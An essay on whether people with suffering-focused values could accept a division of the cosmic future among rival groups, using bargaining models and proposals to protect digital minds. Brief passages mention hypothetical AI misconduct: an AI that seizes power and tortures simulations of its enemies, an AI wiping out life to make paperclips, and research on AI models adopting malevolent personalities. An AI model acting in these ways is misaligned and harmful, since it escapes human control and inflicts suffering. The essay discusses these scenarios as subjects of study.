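# Can those who want to prevent suffering everywhere accept a divided cosmic future?

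## Suffering-focused values and proposals to divide the future

If humans or their successors ever settle other star systems, someone will have to decide who controls the resources there and what to use them for. Some writers on the long-term future propose dividing the reachable universe among groups with rival values, each of which would run its own region as it liked. This arrangement suits people who care mostly about what they themselves will own. It is less obviously attractive to people with suffering-focused views, which give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness or other goods. Many of these people object to suffering wherever it occurs, including in regions that belong to someone else.

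A bare division assigns regions without setting conditions on how each is run. A division with conditions also limits the suffering that each owner may allow. How a suffering-focused person should judge either kind depends a good deal on which suffering-focused view they hold, and these views differ more than their shared label suggests.

### The family of views

Simon Knutsson and Magnus Vinding, in a general introduction to suffering-focused ethics, describe it as a family of views with no sharp boundary. A view is more suffering-focused the more it prioritizes reducing suffering, especially severe suffering, over other aims.

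Strong negative utilitarianism, the simplest suffering-focused view, holds that one should minimise total suffering, or total extreme suffering, whoever experiences it. It gives happiness no weight of its own. Philosophers usually connect the idea with Karl Popper, who wrote that "pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure". In 1958 R. N. Smart raised what is still the standard objection, that the view would require anyone able to end all sentient life at once to do so. Knutsson and Vinding reply that ordinary utilitarianism is at least as vulnerable to this kind of objection, since it would approve of killing everyone, even painfully, if enough happiness followed.

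A second group of views allows happiness to make up for ordinary suffering but not for the worst kind. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, gives this idea an exact form. There is some level of lifetime misery so low that adding even one life at that level makes a population worse, however many happy lives come with it. Mogensen derives the claim from two premises that many people find plausible:

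- Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that fall just short of being worth living.
- Enough of those slightly bad lives can outweigh any group of happy ones.

Suppose that one tortured life were no worse than some number k of slightly bad lives. Then m tortured lives would be no worse than m times k slightly bad ones, which for some m contradicts the first premise. So one tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad lives. But some number of slightly bad lives outweighs all the available happiness, so that happiness cannot compensate for one tortured life either. The proof assumes that one can rank any two populations, that the rankings are never circular, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to it. Mogensen does not endorse the conclusion, and treats its apparent support for extinction as the most serious problem with it. The problem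 is somewhat less serious than for Popper's version, because the threshold might be so low that no such life ever occurs, and because a ranking of outcomes does not by itself determine what anyone should do.

On weak negative views, which are more moderate, happiness counts, but suffering counts more by some finite factor. A mild form of this view may be common among the public. The Center for Reducing Suffering, a small think tank, cites experiments by Caviola and colleagues (2022) in which people on average gave misery somewhat more weight than happiness, even when the experimenters described the two as equally intense.

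Other suffering-focused views do not start from totals. Some authors make reducing suffering a central duty alongside duties to respect life and autonomy. Others write about compassion as a character trait, and the 8th-century Buddhist philosopher Shantideva urged his readers to "dispel the pains of all". Ragnar Ohlsson (1979) defended an absolute prohibition on benefiting people whose lives are already acceptable if doing so results in someone else's death, degradation or unbearable suffering.

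Duty-based and outcome-based views can disagree about whether to accept a divided universe. In Ursula Le Guin's story of Omelas, a city's happiness depends on the misery of one child locked in a cellar, and a few citizens walk away when they learn this. Leaving does nothing for the child, so Mogensen thinks it is better explained as a refusal to be complicit in a wrong than as a judgment that no amount of bliss can compensate for such suffering. He therefore disagrees with readers who take their own sympathy for the leavers as evidence for that judgment. Someone who refuses complicity could perhaps accept a divided universe as long as their own region was free of cruelty and they had signed nothing that permitted it elsewhere, but someone who wants to end the child's suffering could not accept those terms.

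Knutsson and Vinding also defend a more radical thesis, that nothing has positive value for its own sake. On this view, a life or a place can be flawed or flawless, and an empty region is flawless. They acknowledge that this is controversial and say their priorities do not depend on it. Their main argument is that relieving agony is more urgent than creating happiness, because failing to relieve someone in agony is a grave failure with a victim, whereas failing to create another happy being wrongs nobody. In the best-known reply, Thomas Hurka (2010) imagines a world of billions of ecstatic people in which one person has a brief toothache. Strong negative utilitarianism implies that creating nothing would be better, which Hurka calls absurd. Knutsson and Vinding answer that rival theories do worse in other hypothetical cases, and that nobody in practice can create worlds with such a surplus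 of good lives. Hurka's objection is effective against views that count every discomfort, but it does not apply to views that give absolute priority only to extreme suffering.

### What the weight does to a verdict

Numbers make the disagreement between these views easier to see. Suppose a region contains 1,000 units of happiness and 1 unit of suffering, and an even-handed judge would say that one unit of each cancels out. These figures are only illustrative, because no instrument measures such units and people who agree on a general weight for suffering may still disagree about particular kinds of pain. If a person gives suffering a weight of w, the region is worth 1,000 − w.

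| Weight on suffering | Value of the region | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | Strongly good |
| 100 | 900 | Good |
| 1,000 | 0 | Neutral |
| 10,000 | −9,000 | Bad |
| Happiness cannot compensate | No finite weight applies | Bad at any ratio |

The break-even weight is the ratio of happiness to suffering, so an owner can change some critics' verdicts by running the region differently. If the owner cut the suffering to a tenth of a unit, a person with a weight of 10,000 would move from "bad" to "neutral". A person in the bottom row would welcome the same cut but still regard the region as worse than an empty one. Somebody with Mogensen's kind of threshold needs to know whether the one unit consists of many small troubles or includes a single life of torture, which the ratio doesn't show.

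Both values grow with the number of regions, so a thousand such regions are worth 999,000 to the even-handed judge and minus nine million to the person with a weight of 10,000. This is also why people in this field pay so much attention to s-risks, which are risks of astronomical suffering, far beyond what has existed on Earth. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), Brian Tomasik judged that space settlement was more likely to increase total suffering than reduce it. He nevertheless advised people who prioritize preventing suffering to let others pursue settlement in exchange for stronger safeguards against it, an early statement of a conditional bargain.

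Two research organisations work mainly on s-risks. One is the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a charity registered in England and Wales. On its *About us* page, CLR describes its ethical focus as reducing involuntary suffering in humans, animals and possible artificial minds. It holds that extreme suffering "cannot be easily outweighed by large amounts of happiness". The word "easily" leaves open the possibility that enough happiness could outweigh it. On the same page, CLR commits to cooperating with people who hold other values. CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) explains that its research concerns conflict and cooperation between powerful AI systems. By mid-2026, according to CLR's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), one stream of this research examined how AI models come to take on malevolent personalities. The other examined "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to the way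 parties bargain that make a breakdown less harmful without leaving any of them worse off. CLR's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* also recommends broader measures, including stable political institutions that favour compromise.

The other organisation is the Center for Reducing Suffering, which Vinding founded with Tobias Baumann. It has a staff of about three and publishes on suffering-focused ethics and s-risks. In late 2026 it was turning towards AI and space governance. It launched an essay contest on space expansion and future suffering, and was trying to raise $100,000 to hire one or two researchers.

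### Two proposals for dividing the universe

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, contains the simplest version of the proposal. In it, most people hold fairly common-sense moral views, and a smaller group are total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing. The majority takes the Milky Way and builds a common-sense utopia there, while the utilitarians take every other reachable galaxy. Each group gets a future close to the best it could have imagined, and Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that this could hold even if one group were much smaller than the other.

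This is a case of moral trade, an exchange that each side thinks improves the world by its own moral view. In the essay's example, one neighbour is troubled by litter and the other by a lack of recycling, and each agrees to change the habit that bothers the other. The galactic version works because the two groups want different things. Moorhouse and MacAskill are much less hopeful about trade between parties that both have linear values, on which doubling the resources always doubles their value. Both parties would want every galaxy, and a galaxy designed perfectly for one set of values is unlikely to be worth much on the other.

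*Stratified Utopia*, an essay of October 2025, develops the same thought into a layered map. Its author separates "mundane" values, such as family, friends and weekend parties, which human-scale quantities satisfy and which attach to the here and now, from "exotic" values, such as maximising total wellbeing, which grow with resources and are indifferent to place. Mundane values get the space near Earth, and exotic values get the rest. The essay sketches ten shells, numbered from the centre outwards:

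- Level 0 is the present world without atrocities such as factory farming and extreme poverty.
- Levels 1 to 5 add better institutions, long lives, abundance, and then redesigned biological and mechanical bodies.
- Level 6 runs entirely in computer simulation, with recognisably human minds.
- Levels 7 and 8 hold non-human minds and beings in states of optimised welfare.
- Level 9 is whatever arrangement of matter best satisfies idealised values, perhaps with nobody in it who can feel anything.

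The author puts the likelihood of something like this at roughly 5%, the product of four rough guesses: 75% that resources go to those who value them most, 50% that mundane and exotic values have comparable influence when the allocation happens, 45% that holders of the two kinds of values still want different resources by then, and 30% that the allocation lasts. The author offers these numbers tentatively and expects to revise them. One commenter objected that the author had worked backwards from an appealing picture, and the author conceded the point.

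The inner shells are already awkward for a suffering-focused reader, because the author accepts that people there would, by most standards of welfare, live worse lives than people further out, in exchange for tradition and freedom. The author proposes to soften this injustice by moving those who are willing to a higher shell when they die. Another difficulty, raised in the comments, is that some people see wild nature as full of suffering while others would find a fully managed environment a torment, so no division of territory would satisfy both. The author answered that people like Tomasik think in terms of scale and would therefore care far more about the distant galaxies. This is probably true, but it doesn't show that owning some of those galaxies would satisfy them.

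### Gains, no agreement and Nash bargaining

A footnote in *Stratified Utopia* gives a small model of how bargaining theory handles such a split. Mundane values get 100 points from owning all the nearby resources and 1 from owning all the distant ones, while exotic values get 1 point from the nearby resources and 100 from the distant ones. Either side would get 101 points if it owned everything.

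In bargaining theory, each party compares any offer with the no-agreement outcome, which is what happens if talks fail. A deal benefits both sides only if each does better than it would have without one. In the footnote's example, the sides would split each kind of resource equally without an agreement, leaving both with 50.5 points. Under full separation, with everything nearby going to one side and everything distant to the other, each gets 100, a gain of 49.5. If they swap only half of what they could, each ends with 75.25, a gain of 24.75.

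Nash bargaining selects the deal that maximises the product of the parties' gains. Full separation gives 49.5 × 49.5, or about 2,450, while the half-measure gives about 613. Multiplying gains, unlike adding them, favours even deals. Gains of 90 and 5 have a larger sum than gains of 40 and 40, but the products are 450 and 1,600, so the Nash rule selects the even deal. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) compared multiplying and adding gains in experiments on decisions between groups, and found that people strongly preferred the compromises with the highest Nash product.

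The no-agreement outcome also determines how much a party's bargaining power matters. Bargaining power here means a party's share of influence, modelled as its chance of winning if the parties fought for everything. With even chances, and ignoring the damage a fight would do, each side in the footnote's model expects half of 101, or 50.5 again. If the exotic side has only one chance in ten, it expects 10.1 points without a deal and its rival expects 90.9. Full separation still maximises the product of gains, and the weaker side still gets 100 points. A weak party can therefore do very well from a division if it wants what the strong party hardly values.

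Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that timing also affects the result. People with modest, local wants might settle for little today. Once they are extremely rich, their remaining wants may be linear in resources, and much harder to satisfy.

In the footnote's model, each side's score depends only on what happens in its own galaxies. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, a 2026 article by Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor, describes a case where this assumption fails. A million people each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something that everyone values wherever it exists, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of the shared good. If they choose independently, they all choose simulations. If they all switch, each gets a million galaxies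 of the shared good instead of one galaxy of simulations, and is a thousand times better off.

People care about the simulations only in their own region, but they care about the flourishing civilisations in all regions, whoever owns them. For a negative utilitarian, the absence of suffering is entirely a good of the second kind. If the two parties are builders, who want to use as many regions as possible, and reducers, who want only less suffering, the builders' score can be a count of the regions they hold. The reducers' score has to add up the suffering in every region, whoever holds it, so owning half the galaxies does not by itself improve their score.

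## Compare a bare division with having no agreement

Suppose the reducers and the builders are negotiating over 100 equal regions. The reducers have 10% of the bargaining power and the builders have 90%. Every region the builders run contains 1 unit of suffering as a by-product of their activities, while the reducers would leave their regions empty.

If the two sides fought for everything, and the fight did no damage, the builders would have a 90% chance of running all 100 regions, so the expected suffering would be 0.9 × 100 = 90 units. Under a bare division in proportion to bargaining power, the builders run 90 regions and cause 90 units of suffering for certain.

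Reducers who care about the expected total therefore gain nothing from the division. It keeps ten regions free of suffering, which is no better to them than the one chance in ten they already had of winning all 100. Builders with linear values gain nothing either, since they exchange an expected 90 regions for a certain 90. Builders who value each extra region less than the last do gain. If the value they place on territory rises with the square root of the number of regions, the fight is worth 0.9 × √100 = 9 to them and the division is worth √90, or about 9.5. These builders have a reason to want the reducers to sign, but the reducers have no reason to do so unless they get something more in return.

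Attitudes to risk can also change the reducers' answer. Some reducers might think the badness of suffering rises faster than its quantity. If it rises with the square, the expected badness is 0.9 × 10,000 = 9,000 for the fight and 8,100 for the division, so the division is better. Someone whose only aim is a future with no suffering would prefer to fight, because only fighting offers a chance of that, at 10%.

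### What happens if the talks fail

A fight with no damage is only one possible outcome if talks fail. If the reducers expect another outcome, the same division looks very different to them.

| If the talks fail | Expected suffering without a deal | Suffering under a bare division | Result for reducers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides fight for everything, without damage | 90 | 90 | No change |
| Builders settle all 100 regions unopposed | 100 | 90 | 10 better |
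| Nobody settles space | 0 | 90 | 90 worse |
| A war causes 500 units of suffering | 500 | 90 | 410 better |

In practice the reducers would be unsure which row applies. Suppose they think failed talks have an 82% chance of leaving space empty and an 18% chance of leading to the war. The expected suffering without a deal is then 0.18 × 500 = 90 units, the same as under the division. So reducers can be fairly confident that space would stay empty and still lose nothing, in expectation, by signing. If the war would cause 1,000 units, a 9% chance of it makes the two options equal.

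These figures assume that signing the agreement does not change how much settlement takes place. If builders need a secure title before they invest in distant regions, the agreement causes some of the suffering, and reducers have to ask whether they should oppose expansion altogether.

### Whether distant regions are enough

*Stratified Utopia* predicts that negative utilitarians, who think in terms of scale, will care mostly about distant resources. In the worked example, ten regions prevent 10 units of suffering whether they are distant or nearby. Taking distant regions therefore helps the suffering reducers only if it gets them a larger share.

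It would do so if everyone else had modest local wants. Suppose the other party needed only one region, around Earth. The reducers could then take the remaining 99 and leave them empty, and total suffering would fall from 90 units to 1. This would require no conditions on how anyone runs their region.

But the builders in the example want as many regions as they can get, and so would many real people with ambitious values. One commenter on *Stratified Utopia* expected its distant zone to be "divided up between many contending longtermist values". Total utilitarians, for example, would compete with negative utilitarians for the same galaxies. Against such rivals, the reducers again have only their ten regions.

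The author admitted one exception. Someone might assign −1 to any future in which suffering exists on Earth and 0 to all others, and no amount of distant territory would satisfy this person. The author had no good answer to this but thought, probably rightly, that such values were rare. More commonly, a person subtracts 1 for every unit of suffering, wherever it occurs. The argument from scale gives this person a reason to care about all 100 regions, including the 90 that belong to someone else.

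### Views that could accept a bare division

Some suffering-focused people do not add up suffering across the universe, and they might find a bare division acceptable. If someone's duty is to cause no suffering and to allow none where they are in charge, they can fulfil it completely in their ten regions, and the builders are responsible for what happens in the other 90.

This person may still hesitate to sign. An agreement that recognises the builders' right to 90 regions could make the reducers complicit in what happens there. The same worry might lead someone to walk away from Omelas. The reducers could reply that they are only promising not to attack, and that the expected suffering was 90 units even without an agreement. Ohlsson prohibits benefiting people who are already doing well if someone else's unbearable suffering results. Whether this forbids signing depends on whether the agreement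 causes the suffering or it would have happened anyway.

Concern that fades with distance also favours a division. Suppose a person ranks the 100 regions from nearest to farthest and gives each one 90% of the weight of the one before. Their total weight is about 10, and the nearest ten make up about 6.5 of it. A fight for everything then has an expected badness of 9, while a division that gives this person the nearest ten regions has a badness of about 3.5. That is a large improvement, but it depends on getting the nearby regions, which people with everyday values also want most.

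People who give suffering a moderate weight may not object to the builders' regions. If each region also contains 1,000 units of happiness, as in the earlier illustration, someone who gives suffering a weight of 100 would much prefer 90 such regions to empty space. Someone who gives it a weight of 10,000 is in the same position as the reducers.

### A limited say over other people's regions

Some proposals for private regions give outsiders a small say in how owners run them. In one of these, patchwork cosmopolitanism, each stakeholder gets a "bubble" sized in proportion to their stake. For example, if two of three flatmates want red walls and the other wants blue, they should paint blue walls in the third of the flat where that person spends most time, rather than paint everything purple.

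Under patchwork cosmopolitanism, a person's wish about the whole universe applies in every bubble whose owner is indifferent to the matter, but not in bubbles whose owners object.

How much this helps the reducers depends on why the suffering occurs. Suppose that in 30 of the 90 regions the builders could remove the suffering without losing anything and don't care whether they do. Under the rule, they would remove it, and total suffering would fall to 60 units. In the other 60 regions, removing it would slow the builders down, so they are not indifferent, and the rule gives the reducers' wish no weight, however slight the delay and however severe the suffering. The rule is better than a bare division, but it mainly prevents suffering that owners would have agreed to remove if asked.

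*The ELYSIUM Proposal* would give every person a separate utopia. It includes some baseline rules, such as a ban on unwanted torture, so it is not strictly a bare division. Its author acknowledged in the comments that preferences about the whole universe cause difficulties, but thought they mattered less to people than having a place of their own. A critic replied that a ban on torture would not protect a mind that agrees to its own creation and then suffers because of how it works internally, without anyone torturing it.

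The author also suggested letting anyone block a particular computation in someone else's utopia by giving up as many resources as it uses. The system would then destroy both sets of resources. In the worked example, the reducers could sacrifice all ten of their regions to shut down ten of the builders' regions, which would reduce the suffering from 90 units to 80. The reducers would lose nothing they value, because they were going to leave their regions empty.

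The critic saw a serious flaw in how little people would have to give up to use the mechanism. Ten people with modest needs could use it to kill nine people they disliked while losing almost nothing they cared about. The author expected the waste to encourage both sides to negotiate. The reducers might then do better by trading their regions for improvements in the builders' regions.

### Private utopias and "denosing"

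In the December 2021 essay *Morality Is Scary*, computer scientist Wei Dai argued that most people use moral beliefs to compete for status, and that only a few try to work out what their values should be. An AI that faithfully carried out people's wishes might therefore still produce suffering on an astronomical scale. Part of Dai was more afraid of many such futures than of one in which an AI wiped out all life to make paperclips.

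Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, replied in the comments that a reasonable way of combining people's values would lead at worst to a private utopia for each person, as isolated from the others as that person wished. Each utopia could contain any number of people created by the AI. Dai asked what would stop owners from punishing simulated enemies or creating low-status people to lord over. Under Kosoy's system, owners would need the consent of anyone who already existed before simulating them, but they could still create new people to dominate. Kosoy conceded that this could be bad but still preferred it to the paperclips.

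Dai then explained that the fear came from the selfish and negative-utilitarian parts of Dai's own thinking. Kosoy answered that Dai had no selfish reason to be scared as long as Dai was one of the AI's "customers". Kosoy offered no similar reassurance for the negative-utilitarian part, and it is hard to see what one could have been, because a private utopia for Dai would not help people whom someone else creates in order to dominate them.

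Kosoy assumed that everyone would die if there were no agreement, reasoning that something like this would happen if nobody built an aligned AI. Bargaining would then give each participant a result at least as good as death. Under Nash bargaining, a person whom millions of others wanted to hurt might get a result only slightly better than death. Kosoy therefore preferred the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives every participant the same fraction of the largest gain they could have hoped for.

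A strict negative utilitarian would find "everyone dies" an unusually attractive no-agreement outcome. Smart's objection to negative utilitarianism, which Knutsson (2019) examines in *The world destruction argument*, rests on this preference. In Kosoy's bargain, the preference gives reducers a veto. They score an empty universe at 0 and any plan in which the builders run even one region with suffering in it below 0, so they would reject every such plan. Their veto would be weaker if the deaths were painful or if the machines that replaced humanity could suffer, since the no-agreement outcome would then score below 0 as well.

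Kosoy later proposed an extra step, "denosing", to deal with preferences about other people's lives. It separates the things a person i might care about into that person's own experiences (xᵢ), the experiences of the other participants (x₋ᵢ), and everything else (y), which no participant observes directly. If u is the person's original utility function, the denosed version is:

(Dᵢu)(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ, y) = max over x′ of u(xᵢ, x′, y)

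Person i's denosed function assumes that everyone else is having whatever experiences i would most like them to have. The participants first bargain using these functions, with "everyone dies" as the no-agreement outcome. They then bargain again using their original preferences, with the plan from the first round as the new no-agreement outcome.

Only people who are alive when the AI starts count as participants. If the builders create a being that suffers, its suffering would therefore seem to belong to y. Ordinary denosing leaves preferences about y in place, so the reducers would still have their veto in the first round. For outliers, Kosoy suggested "amplified denosing", which also assumes that y is as good as it could be.

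Amplified denosing would badly hurt the reducers. In the first round, they would bargain as if no region contained any suffering. They only wanted regions to keep them empty, so they would have no reason to claim any, and the builders could finish the round with all 100. In the second round, the reducers' real preferences count again, but their starting point is now 100 units of suffering instead of 0. That starting point is 10 units worse than a bare division.

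Another commenter raised the technical problem that someone might want to experience another person's suffering in complete detail. Denosing would not remove this wish, because the suffering would then be part of the wisher's own experiences. Kosoy hoped that a mathematical theory still under development would rule out such cases.

### Whether denosing is fair to negative utilitarians

The same commenter worried that Kosoy might end up removing the concerns of altruists who want to prevent s-risks, because they would be among the people most willing to let the bargain fail. Kosoy was comfortable applying the stronger form to negative utilitarians "who would truly stick to their guns", but doubted there were many.

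There is a good argument for taking away their veto. If a single committed negative utilitarian could block every future that contained any suffering, billions of people might have no future. Kosoy also wanted to protect people from interference. If most people were disgusted by gay sex, for example, they might want to prevent it everywhere. Kosoy would rather tolerate objectionable things at a distance than let other people control Kosoy's life.

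But unlike the couple in Kosoy's example, who take part in the bargain and have consented to what they are doing, a being that someone creates in order to dominate it has no part in the bargain. Only people who care about what happens in other people's regions will speak for it, and amplified denosing removes that concern from the first round. Kosoy argued that if existing people wanted others to treat future people well, the bargain would take this wish into account and future people would be safe. Under amplified denosing, though, the wish has an effect only if the people who hold it can win something in the second round, after they have lost their best starting point.

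Kosoy could remove the veto without doing this. A footnote in the same discussion mentions another no-agreement outcome, in which the AI picks one participant at random and does whatever that person wants. If 90% of the participants are builders, the expected suffering is 90 units. The reducers could no longer block every plan, but they would still support any plan with less than 90 units and oppose any plan with more. Since this treats the reducers' preferences like everyone else's, amplified denosing seems harsher than necessary.

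It would also punish honesty. If committed negative utilitarians lose influence because they refuse to compromise, they will do better by pretending to be flexible.

A different solution is to give the potential victims a share. The essay on patchwork cosmopolitanism describes a world with only two people, Alice and Bob, and two chickens. Alice thinks a human deserves ten times as much influence as a chicken, so her system gives each human 10/22 of the resources and each chicken 1/22. Bob's system gives each of the four a quarter. The chickens' combined share is about 9% under Alice's system and 50% under Bob's. A negative utilitarian would have much less need to speak for beings that had a real share, although someone would first have to decide which beings qualify.

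### How the no-agreement outcome changes a Nash bargain

Suppose that n people each want only to exist, and that one other person wants as few people as possible to exist. If the no-agreement outcome is an empty world, this last person is completely satisfied with it and will veto any agreement. One way to avoid this is to work out the bargain that would result if each participant in turn were absent, and to use each person's worst result as their no-agreement score. The n people then start from not existing, and the other person starts from a world in which all n exist. If each of the n people exists with probability p, the product of the gains is pⁿ × n(1 − p), which is highest when p = n/(n + 1).

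With nine people who want to exist, p is 0.9. Applied to the regions, this would mean that builders run 90 and ten stay empty. So a rule designed to stop one person from dominating the bargain gives the reducers the same ten regions as the bare division does.

The choice matters in less extreme cases too. In *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, John (2025) supports a system in which influence over the future depends on how many people care about something and how much. In the comments, John suggested Nash bargaining for this, and acknowledged that when two groups want exactly opposite things, their preferences cancel out and no trade can benefit both. A commenter who had used Nash bargaining to divide a budget between moral worldviews warned that the results depended heavily on the no-agreement outcome. In the commenter's example, holders of Worldview 1 care about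 everyone's suffering in proportion to its amount, while holders of Worldview 2 care about local matters and ignore even immense suffering elsewhere.

| No-agreement outcome | Option | Gain for worldview 1 | Gain for worldview 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The status quo | A | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| The status quo | B | 4 | 6 | **24** |
| The worst possible world | A | 10,002 | 12 | **120,024** |
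| The worst possible world | B | 10,004 | 8 | 80,032 |

Nash bargaining selects option B if the parties start from the status quo, and option A if they start from the worst possible world. Each worldview's preferences are the same in both cases, and worldview 1 still prefers B by 2 points.

This happens because a product responds to proportional differences. Measured from the status quo, B doubles worldview 1's gain compared with A. Measured from the worst possible world, B increases that gain by only 0.02%, while A gives worldview 2 a gain 50% larger than B does. People who care about everyone's suffering can imagine a far worse world than people who care only about their own surroundings, so measuring from the worst world makes them look almost fully satisfied by any outcome that isn't close to the worst. Even a small shift in the starting point can change the result. If it drops by 2 points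 for worldview 2, as in the example, a drop of more than 2 points for worldview 1 is enough.

The commenter's project began with a no-agreement outcome that resembles a bare division, in which each worldview received a slice of the budget to spend as it wished. There was usually an option that suited each worldview very well, so everyone preferred their own slice to any compromise. Switching to a neutral zero point produced compromises, but many participants would rather have kept their slice. Reducers, unusually, have little use for a slice of their own, so they would be keen to trade it, while the builders might be content with theirs. The commenter noted that whoever is happy with the no-agreement outcome gets disproportionate bargaining power.

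John agreed that this was a problem, especially with many people and many options. He expected that any workable system would have to sacrifice somebody or give up some desirable feature. He also saw that people have no reason to take part in a system that leaves them worse off than they would have been without it.

Someone who designs a bargaining system can choose what happens without an agreement, and that choice can give negative utilitarians a veto (if it is "everyone dies") or almost no influence (if it is "the worst possible world"). Reducers deciding whether to sign an actual agreement must instead predict what would happen if they refused. They should expect both sides to argue about this prediction in bad faith, since builders benefit if everyone fears a war and reducers benefit if everyone believes space would stay empty. In the worked example, those two predictions differ by 500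 units of suffering, while the ten regions offered to the reducers would prevent only 10.

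## Decide what to demand for digital minds

Conditions on how the builders run their 90 regions could prevent up to 90 units of suffering, nine times as much as the reducers' own regions would. Many of these conditions would have to protect digital minds, which run on computers and may be able to suffer. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) predicts that almost all future beings will be digital, because they can multiply faster than humans, use less energy and travel between stars more easily. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin point out that electronic circuits are so much faster than brains that a digital mind could conceivably experience many lifetimes in a few hours.

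### How another region could make digital minds suffer

Owners might cause suffering without wanting to or even knowing it. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines programs that contain "suffering subroutines", components that suffer while doing useful work. For example, a program that learns to run a factory might have a part that experiences each mistake as something like pain. Tomasik compares this to pollution, since the owner wants the product and has no use for the harm. Such an owner would usually accept a substitute, and Tomasik suggests switching to algorithms that don't suffer, even if they cost slightly more, though someone would first have to find out which algorithms suffer.

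Owners might also want digital workers and train them by methods that hurt. For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts in February and March 2025, including philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers. Some thought digital minds could suffer most during training, because it relies on strong reward and punishment signals. But the median estimate was that only 10% of digital minds' welfare, good or bad, would occur before anyone put them to work. Companies can copy a trained mind cheaply and run it in huge numbers, so years of monotonous work could matter more than a short, painful training. Some respondents hoped that developers would link success at a task with pleasant experiences, and that happier minds would be more productive. If they are right, owners have a selfish reason to use painless methods, and will use painful ones only where those get better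 results.

Simulations run for research or entertainment could also contain suffering. A researcher might, for example, simulate a society to see how it responds to a famine. Tomasik suggests that simulations of wildlife could skip the computations that make the virtual animals suffer, and the same might work for simulated people. This would fail if the suffering influences the behaviour under study and no unconscious process can imitate that influence. Entertainment should be easier, because most audiences would probably be satisfied with characters that behave like people but feel nothing. But owners may not bother to check whether their characters feel anything. Of the kinds of AI covered in a 2023 national US survey, people had the least moral concern for video game characters and the most for exact copies of human brains (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024, *What Do People Think about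 Sentient AI?*).

Finally, some owners might want the suffering itself. Wei Dai worried about people who would punish simulated enemies or create low-status people to dominate, and Forethought mentions an AI that tortures simulations of its enemies after taking power. A lifelike puppet would satisfy an owner who only wants to see somebody grovel. An owner who insists on a real victim will not accept any substitute, so reducers would have to get an outright ban. (Suffering created as leverage over the reducers calls for separate protections.)

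Nobody knows which of these sources would be largest. Caviola and Saad asked what share of digital minds humans would create intentionally. The median answer was 37%, with answers clustered near none, around half and near all. The question was about intending to create a mind, not to hurt one. It also covered only minds with at least roughly a human capacity for welfare, which leaves out most suffering subroutines.

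### What the reducers could ask for

The mildest demand is a ban on extreme suffering. Few owners need to cause it, and even people who want some hardship in their utopias might accept the limit. Kosoy would be bored by a world where nothing bad happens, but would rule out true death, permanent damage to a mind and eternal torture. The ban would satisfy people who think happiness can compensate for everything except the worst suffering. A negative utilitarian who counts all suffering would get much less from it, because a region could still contain any amount of ordinary misery. The two sides would also have to decide what counts as extreme in minds that may have nothing like human pain. Perhaps moderate distress should count if a fast computer prolongs it for a million subjective years.

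A welfare standard for designs would go further. Before running a new kind of mind, an owner would have to show that it does not suffer in normal use. A single design may have billions of copies, so one check could protect all of them. The standard would also cover a mind that suffers because of how it works internally, which a critic of *The ELYSIUM Proposal* thought a ban on torture would miss. But minds that keep learning may drift from the approved design, and a dishonest owner could pass the test by removing the outward signs of distress. An owner could also comply by building servants who love being servants. A negative utilitarian would not object to this, but some experts surveyed by Caviola and Saad think that shaping a mind's preferences violates its rights.

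Reducers could also demand that every mind have a way to end its own suffering. Forethought mentions a right to be turned off on request, and milder versions would let a mind mute its pain or leave an unpleasant interaction. This demand relies on the mind's own knowledge of how it feels, so outsiders don't need to measure its suffering. But it protects only minds that can understand and use the option. A subroutine cannot ask for anything, and an owner could train a worker never to ask. Being turned off also does little good if the owner immediately starts another copy, so the right would have to restrict restarting as well. A mind that wants to keep living should also have a way to end its suffering without being turned off.

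Kosoy's system already bans copying existing people without their consent. The parties to the agreement have an obvious interest in this ban because it would protect them from enemies who want to punish a replica of them. It also fits public opinion, since people care a lot about exact copies of human brains. The ban is strict, but it does nothing for newly invented minds, and an owner could get around it by changing a few of the victim's memories unless it also covered near-copies. The dead cannot consent, so the agreement would need a separate rule for them.

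The strongest demand is that nobody create any mind that might suffer. This would remove the need to measure suffering or to trust an owner's reports about it. Some owners would lose little, because unconscious software could do their work. Builders who want to fill the universe with happy people would have to give up most of what they value, unless someone can design minds that feel pleasure but cannot suffer. If the builders have become digital themselves, the demand might rule out their own existence too.

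Caviola and Saad asked about a temporary version, a halt on creating digital minds until 2040, and told respondents to ignore whether anyone could enforce it. The median answer was 5 on a scale from 1 (definitely bad) to 7 (definitely good), and only 8 of 65 people thought a halt would be bad. Supporters wanted time to learn how to design happier minds. Opponents feared that people would create digital minds more suddenly, and in larger numbers, once the halt ended and much more computing power was available. They also feared that the halt would become permanent, which would be a great loss if digital lives are good, though reducers would not see it as one.

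The same survey asked what digital minds' total welfare would be ten years after the first one exists. About 20% of respondents expected it to be negative, while most expected it to be neutral or positive. This offers reducers limited comfort, because total welfare is happiness minus suffering, and a region with a strongly positive total could still contain a great deal of suffering.

### The robot compromise

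Tomasik describes a case in which a robotics company trains its robots with an algorithm that works extremely well but makes them suffer consciously. Robot welfarists campaign for a law against it. After a long fight in the legislature, the two sides reach a compromise that lets the company use the algorithm only if it shows an ethics committee a clear need. The company then causes much less suffering and keeps the uses that matter most to it. Tomasik compares the arrangement to present-day disputes about animal testing.

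Suppose that all the suffering in the builders' 90 regions comes from this algorithm, and that committees approve one use in ten. If every use causes the same amount of suffering, the total falls from 90 units to 9. But if the builders then apply for ten times as many uses and the committees still approve one in ten, the total returns to 90. A limit on the total would prevent this. The committees could also forbid repeating a painful training run when a copy of an already trained robot would do, since copying causes no further training pain.

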